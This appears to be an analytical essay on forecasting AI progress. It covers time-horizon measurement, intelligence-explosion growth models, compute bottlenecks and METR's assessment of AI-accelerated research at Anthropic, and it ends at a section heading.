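Lewis objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units, which would be a problem even if tasks were measured perfectly. On METR's enlarged test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The horizon grew by about 1.2 doublings in the two and a half months between these models, but if every hour counted equally, that growth would be more progress than in the entire earlier history of AI.

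Epoch's index has the same problem, though less obviously. On a typical benchmark, its S-shaped formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other formulas can fit benchmark results equally well but would give different gaps between models.

Some claims about speed survive a change of scale and others do not. Let c be a model's true ability and y the measured score, with y = g(c) for some smooth, rising function g. The speed and acceleration of the score are then

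y′ = g′(c) · c′

y″ = g′(c) · c″ + g″(c) · (c′)²

If g is curved, the last term can make steady progress look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration. A claim that progress is gradually speeding up therefore depends on the choice of scale. An abrupt change shows up equally on every smooth scale, because g′(c) is the same just before and just after it. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on one such scale, its speed doubles on all of them. The 2024 break in both METR's and Epoch's series looks more like an abrupt change than a gradual one.

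Lewis suspects the two series share a measurement error. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so tests and models change together. If newer tests covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, for example, a slowdown could look like steady progress. Epoch's formula can correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts.

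The objection is weaker for METR's series, because METR gives old and new models the same tasks. One known distortion in that series also strengthens the case for a break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes that November. The doubling time was about six months between the first two models and 3.7 months between the last two. But most of the first rise was within the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If ability had improved at a constant rate, time horizons should have grown more slowly after that stretch, but they grew faster. This comparison mixes two versions of METR's test, and the estimate of difficulty relies on the kind of formula Lewis questions. Even so, the comparison makes a real speed-up around 2024 the better explanation, at least for software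 tasks.

### Forecasting what AI gets done

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting outcomes, such as a company's revenue or the number of research tasks that AI completes. Revenue can be measured without defining intelligence, and it has no maximum score. Real work can also remain difficult after models have outgrown the usual tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

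Estimates of AI ability based on completed tasks can differ greatly from those based on benchmarks. For 1 September 2026, Naam used Epoch's index to estimate that the best 80% time horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). He considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could exceed 80% success, and an 80% time horizon would mean little. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, so that the success rate stays flat while ability rises. Forecasting results on a fixed sample of tasks would avoid this problem until models solved nearly all of that sample too.

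Revenue depends on prices, competitors and the supply of chips as well as on what models can do. A small lead in ability can also bring in much more revenue. Lewis compares this to football, where the best players can earn many times as much as ordinary professionals without running ten times as fast. Faster revenue growth would therefore be weak evidence that models were improving faster. Revenue has also been harder to predict than benchmark scores, as the survey for 2025 showed.

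## What would let AI research keep speeding itself up?

Past trends cannot show whether AI progress will keep accelerating, so forecasters also look for a mechanism that would make each doubling quicker than the last. The usual candidate dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdid every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument leaves open how fast this would happen and whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

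*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early attempt to quantify how AI research could speed itself up. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI did the research behind faster computer chips. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the digital researchers would then run twice as fast, finishing the second doubling in one year and the third in six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real chips, however, have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

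In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a mind gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. Drawing on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, he concluded that there would be an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", as quoted in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That range is too wide to be much use to a forecaster.

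Recent work uses Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth to get narrower answers. In the model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and technology keeps growing exponentially only because the number of researchers does too. AI changes the outcome because better software can supply more researchers.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. The model is

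dS/dt = a · E^λ · S^(1−β)

Here E is research effort and a is a constant. The number λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. At λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = a · E^λ ÷ S^β

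While humans do the research, E rises only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

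r = λ ÷ β > 1

The table sets β to 1 and measures time in units of the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 | Time for 20 | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 | the same | 5 | 10 | 20 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 6.7 | 20 | 101 | infinite |

At r = 1.2 the growth is hyperbolic, and doubling times shrink slightly faster than on the curve behind *AI 2027*. An r that high could supply some of the justification that titotal found missing, although doubling software efficiency is not the same as doubling the time horizon. At r = 0.8 software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. After twenty doublings, the next one takes 16 times as long as the first.

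The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates also give an r of 1.2, but with a β of only 0.25. Each doubling is then 3% shorter than the last, and an endless series of doublings would take about 29 times as long as the first one, instead of 7.7 times.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both been growing at steady rates, then E^λ and S^β must have been rising together. In that case efficiency doubles r times whenever effort doubles, so researchers can estimate r by comparing the two growth rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this in 2024 for computer vision, the field that trains software to interpret images. Training efficiency there had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that returns of this kind could let AI progress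 accelerate once AI did the research. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted the figure in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
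| Researchers would have no new, larger scale of hardware to find ideas for | 1.7 |
| Ideas will get harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the original figure, and the downward ones divide the result by more than three. Several of the adjustments are largely guesswork. For the first, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, choosing a value between the 1.7 estimated from small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 estimated from studies of human productivity. They give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r exceeds 1.

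In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals start at 0.73 and 0.38.

They also estimated r from a single company's growth. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two thirds of the research input and labour for one third, r is about 0.96.

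Both measures miss research that spills over from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Accounting for limited computing power could lower the estimate. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model, holding computing power fixed divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how far extra labour can replace computing power.

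In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated what the paper-based estimates would mean if they still held after full automation. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and started from a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

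That result depends on an unusual value of λ. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their rate of progress, but growth models normally assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months if λ is exactly 1 and after about 37 months if λ is Davidson and Houlden's 0.6. A forecaster could agree with Chan and colleagues about r and still expect the tenfold pace well over a year later than they do.

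Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Software and computing power grew together in the past, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may really have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small ones. Correcting for this would lower r. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Data from inside the companies could narrow the range, but even a precise estimate of r from past data would still describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips.

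### One jump or a compounding rise

An AI system that replaced human researchers would speed up research even if r were below 1. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. AI researchers' overall estimates implied that software would then improve about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of gain implied 28 times. A simple growth model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

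This jump happens only once, and whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r. The next table shows doublings of software efficiency after such a change, assuming that efficiency had previously doubled every three months. It uses Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.3 for λ, which already accounts for the computing power that experiments need.

| Jump in pace, and r | Doublings in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
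|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, steady growth | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Twofold, r = 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Eightfold, r = 0.8 | 6.8 | 12 | 19 |
| Eightfold, r = 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Eightfold, r = 1.2 | 9.2 | 23 | infinite after 11 months |

For a forecast three months ahead, the size of the first jump matters much more than r. Even a speed-up that is already fading produces nearly five years' worth of software improvement in the first year. It would also be hard to tell from early results whether progress was compounding, because in the table an eightfold jump leads to between 7 and 9 doublings after three months whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

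AI is likely to take over research gradually. As it does more of the work, research speeds up, which can look like compounding even if r is below 1. Forecasters can tell the two apart only once there is little left to automate.

The term "recursive self-improvement" obscures this distinction. In a July 2026 note on the economics of the subject, METR (2026) observed that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the first definition but may never happen under the second. The note focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", which needs no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input.

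### Work that stays at human speed

The model supposes that AI does all the research. If a share u of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/s)

The share of work that stays at human speed limits the overall speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, making the rest 10 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making it 100 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.2. The overall speedup stays below 10 however fast the AI becomes. If 1% stays at human speed, the limit is 100.

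The compounding also ends if people keep doing a fixed share of the research. Once people are the bottleneck, doubling software efficiency adds almost nothing to research effort, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. For acceleration to continue, the human share of the work has to keep shrinking as AI gets faster.

Tasks that need judgement will probably be the last to be automated. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so a model can saturate them without showing that it knows which idea to try next. They also report that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's own research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

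But models have made some progress on judgement. In a 2025 experiment, they predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If people are slow at picking the best experiment, a company could run fifty and keep the one that works, provided it has enough chips. A growth model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek shows that automation can in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. However, nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

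Companies may also keep people involved on purpose. Davidson and Houlden's scenario has no pauses for staff to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or take legal advice. If those pauses took a tenth of the original working time and nobody shortened them, research could speed up at most tenfold.

### When the easy ideas run out

Even with full automation, progress keeps accelerating only if r stays above 1. Each idea can be found only once, and researchers have already made some of the easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. In that paper's model, each extra 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent. At r = 1.2, doubling all the research ever done makes progress only about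 15% faster, so a small fall in r would end the acceleration.

How long r stays above 1 depends partly on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's first 30 years of learning take the equivalent of about 10^24 computer operations. If the first AI able to take over AI research needs 10^28 to train, as they suppose, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They think the limit lies well beyond the brain, because people see little data and nerve signals are slow. They allow for total efficiency gains of between 10^6 and 10^16 times. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

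In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 with 44 doublings left before the limit, so it drops below 1 after about seven. By then the pace is only about a sixth faster than it was just after the initial eightfold jump. So in the median case, nearly all of the speedup comes from that jump, and the feedback mainly keeps the speedup from fading quickly. Across all their simulations, about 60% fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% fit in at least ten years of progress.

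The even decline in r is a modelling choice. Davidson and Houlden say it could be too aggressive or too conservative, and a new approach to AI could provide more easy ideas. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out that friction usually bends hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when this will happen in AI research, which AI has only begun to automate.

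### How short can a cycle get?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea made the AI researchers better at once. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so infinitely many cycles would have to fit into that time.

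Suppose each cycle takes at least three months, so at most eight fit into two years. If each of the eight doubles software efficiency, growth is exponential and software ends up 256 times as efficient. If they instead multiply efficiency by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on up to 9, growth is superexponential and the total gain is about 360,000-fold. A minimum cycle time therefore prevents efficiency from becoming infinite within two years, but a forecaster who assumed steady doubling could still underestimate the gain by a factor of about 1,400.

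Ord thinks it more plausible that each cycle will bring a similar proportional gain. In that case progress speeds up while AI is shortening the cycle, settles into a faster exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A trend fitted to the first phase would predict far too much for the second. (Ord writes r for the quantity 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

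The most obvious lower limit on how long each round of improvement takes is the training run, which can last three months or more. A company could shorten its runs by using some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of ability. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model of AI progress, with about one in six efficiency doublings going toward shorter runs, the chance of three years of progress happening in one year hardly changed. Companies can also keep improving the same model after its main training run, which is much quicker. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, designing the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades.

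### Gains where nobody can check the answer

AI research is better suited than most work to training on checkable answers, because an AI system can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where real-world feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Ord warns that performance may level off wherever answers can't be checked, even if efficiency grows without limit.

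This could stall the loop, since the judgement needed to choose a research direction is hard to score. It could also leave the loop running but make its results narrower than the word "explosion" suggests. The basic model describes a growing number of AI researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill say infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar idea. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a gain in ability is worth more than the model assumes and the true r is higher.

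METR lists reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including skills specific to AI research and shortages of data and computing power. It does not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Researchers could test the role of data most directly. After 2028, new text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. If better data accounts for most past software gains, AI systems doing research alone in a data centre might improve more slowly than the estimates of r imply. Past studies had to rely on published papers, in which algorithms and data usually changed at once, so Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments to separate their effects.

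## Could a shortage of computing power stop the speed-up?

AI researchers, whether people or machines, usually have to train models and compare the results to find out which ideas work, and that takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90% going to experiments. More efficient software can give a company many more automated researchers, but it doesn't add chips. How much this speeds up research depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

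### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Ryan Greenblatt gives one possible formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The formula sets today's labour and compute (computing power) to 1. If everyone at a company worked ten times as fast on the same chips, research would go about 3.5 times as fast. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, research would go 2 or 5 times as fast instead. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

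The main alternative treats labour and compute as strong complements, like bakers and ovens. If the two count equally, the formula is

speed of research = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

Ten times the labour now gives a speed of 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times today's. With unlimited labour, the 0.1 falls to zero, and research goes only twice as fast as today.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0.5 in the strong-complements formula. When it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research, but the cap can be high. The table shows the speed of research with fixed compute. Its first row uses Greenblatt's exponents, and the others weight labour and compute equally.

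| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. By his formula, employees would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and computing power are strong complements, even unlimited labour would raise the pace only 1.7 times. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported for Mythos. If Greenblatt is right about the one-third share, Anthropic's estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.6, near the bottom of the table. Greenblatt doubts that so large a gain in labour would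 only double the pace.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to swap:

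ln(compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so high that abundant AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

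An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company starts using 400 times as much of it per employee. Measured in compute, the response to the price is huge, with an elasticity of 2.6. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 400-fold. The company can run no more full-size experiments per employee than before, and each one costs 40 times as much relative to wages. Measured in full-size experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the higher price hasn't led the company to replace experiments with staff.

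The estimate based on full-size experiments rests on very little data. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit looks so good (R² of 0.98). The 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments implies a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make the estimate badly wrong.

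The raw-compute estimate has problems too. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if the estimate were right. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. In their theory, any value below 1 rules out explosive growth on fixed compute, unless ideas get easier to find. But even at 0.89 the ceiling is about 300 times today's speed, so the lower estimate matters less for a two-year forecast.

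Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They also try to avoid the formula by estimating how much research effort each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more compute or staff if a point adds at least 15%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, comes to 9% a point. Even 9% is an overestimate, because it counts a gain in labour as an equal gain in research. Under Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour yields 2.15 times the research, or about 5% a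 point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over the past two years may understate the gain from the next few points.

### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a compute shortage probably won't matter much until late in a speed-up. Economists' estimates for other industries correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the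 median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. This is weak evidence, but if the guesses are even roughly right, the cap must be higher than twice today's speed.

Davidson also suggests that in a company with abundant AI labour and no new chips, AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and rewrite code to run faster. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. More efficient algorithms would also help, because halving the compute needed to train a model of a given ability lets the company run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Early gains of this kind were small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

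Sceptics reply that small experiments can mislead, and that efficiency gains don't increase the number of full-size ones. Davidson answers that for a decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is his best evidence because it is historical, but it isn't decisive, since the number of researchers was also growing.

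Some of those improvements also paid off only because training runs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains on more compute. Even a brilliant team of AI researchers would then produce ideas that the company couldn't use with the chips it had. But researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

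Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this seems to understate its effect. With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Davidson puts the chance of an extreme speed-up, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%.

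### If time horizons follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a much more pessimistic assumption, that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting research. In their model, a time horizon depends on the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute. Algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and the constant of proportionality is λ/β, the returns to research. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, then

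growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ measures how much a time horizon grows with training compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Their estimate of about 0.45 means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top.

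The equation implies that halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The 80% time horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. The delays are even longer if the levelling off at the top is real.

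These delays are not evidence against a software-only speed-up because, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, extra AI researchers have no effect in the model. In a variant that includes human staff, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute growth in that variant fell from fourfold a year to twofold, AI would have to raise the growth of research labour from 1.6-fold a year, the rate for OpenAI's staff, to almost sevenfold to keep time horizons on trend.

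Data from 2026 fit the model poorly. OpenAI's compute and time horizons had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons METR now reports should need roughly tenfold growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so the two companies' compute would grow between 4.5-fold and sixfold a year. Some of that compute serves customers, so research compute could be growing faster or slower. Still, compute alone probably doesn't explain the faster trend. Reasoning models are one likely cause, and AI's help with research may be another. However, how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from compute is disputed.

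The predicted slowdown is untested because it doesn't begin until about 2028. It already matters less for some milestones because the trend is now faster. At METR's latest growth rate, the 50% time horizon reaches one month of work in September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown would be more likely to delay later milestones, such as a one-year time horizon or high reliability on month-long tasks.

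### Chips, power and money

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in volume. Supply can still jump, as it did when the computing power of the chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

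Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because agents also depend on memory and on the connections between chips. If both rates hold for two years, the world will be able to run about 21 times as many agents on about 7 times the compute. AI labour would then be growing faster than the compute available for experiments, and the elasticity matters most under those conditions.

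Leading AI companies' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while, but not for long, because most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, by Epoch AI's estimate. If these companies together held 40% of the world's compute, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would have nearly all of it within two years.

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, limited production in 2025, according to an earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sites and electricity have been less of an obstacle so far. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Local opposition is growing, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and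 $85 billion worth over three years. That is small next to the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described as too little to meet demand.

Money looks like the firmest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Total AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so two more years of growth at that rate would take it past $6 trillion. Investment growth will probably slow before then. If investment stopped growing, the computing power added each year would still grow about 1.5-fold annually because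 chips are improving. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute growth that slow would eventually stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to about a year. In Greenblatt's formula, AI labour could offset much of that slowdown.

### What would tell the two views apart

While compute keeps growing quickly, Greenblatt's formula and the strong-complements formula give similar forecasts. The table shows the speed of research compared with today.

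| Change in inputs | Greenblatt's formula | Strong complements |
|---|---|---|
| Same labour, 4 times the compute | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 times the labour, 4 times the compute | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times the labour, 4 times the compute | 23 | 7.7 |

The gap appears when labour grows faster than compute, and it appears sooner if research is limited by the number of full-size experiments a company can run. In that case, a company that quadruples both its compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more of them than before, and ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast.

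If labour and compute are strong complements, research should slow soon after compute growth does, even while AI takes over more of the work, and a company with better AI researchers but fewer chips should fall behind. If labour can replace compute, such a company should keep up, and improvements found in small experiments should carry over to large models.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It would have had little reason to do this if, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, compute for experiments were the only limit on research. But the share may have started very small, and even if labour and compute are strong complements, extra labour is useful while labour is the scarcer input.

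Tracking how AI labour's share of companies' research budgets changes as AI labour gets cheaper would be more informative. With an elasticity above 1, that share would grow. With an elasticity well below 1, it would eventually shrink, because the money would go to experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of those budgets goes to running AI models.

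## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thinks AI is the main reason. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published figures are consistent with anything from almost no speed-up to nearly a tripling of the pace.

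### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list of the data from METR, which includes measurements from different stages of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

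METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information before publication. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews.

METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Publishing everything might not end the argument, since METR noted that much of the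 hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for their result.

### Between 1.1 and 2.9

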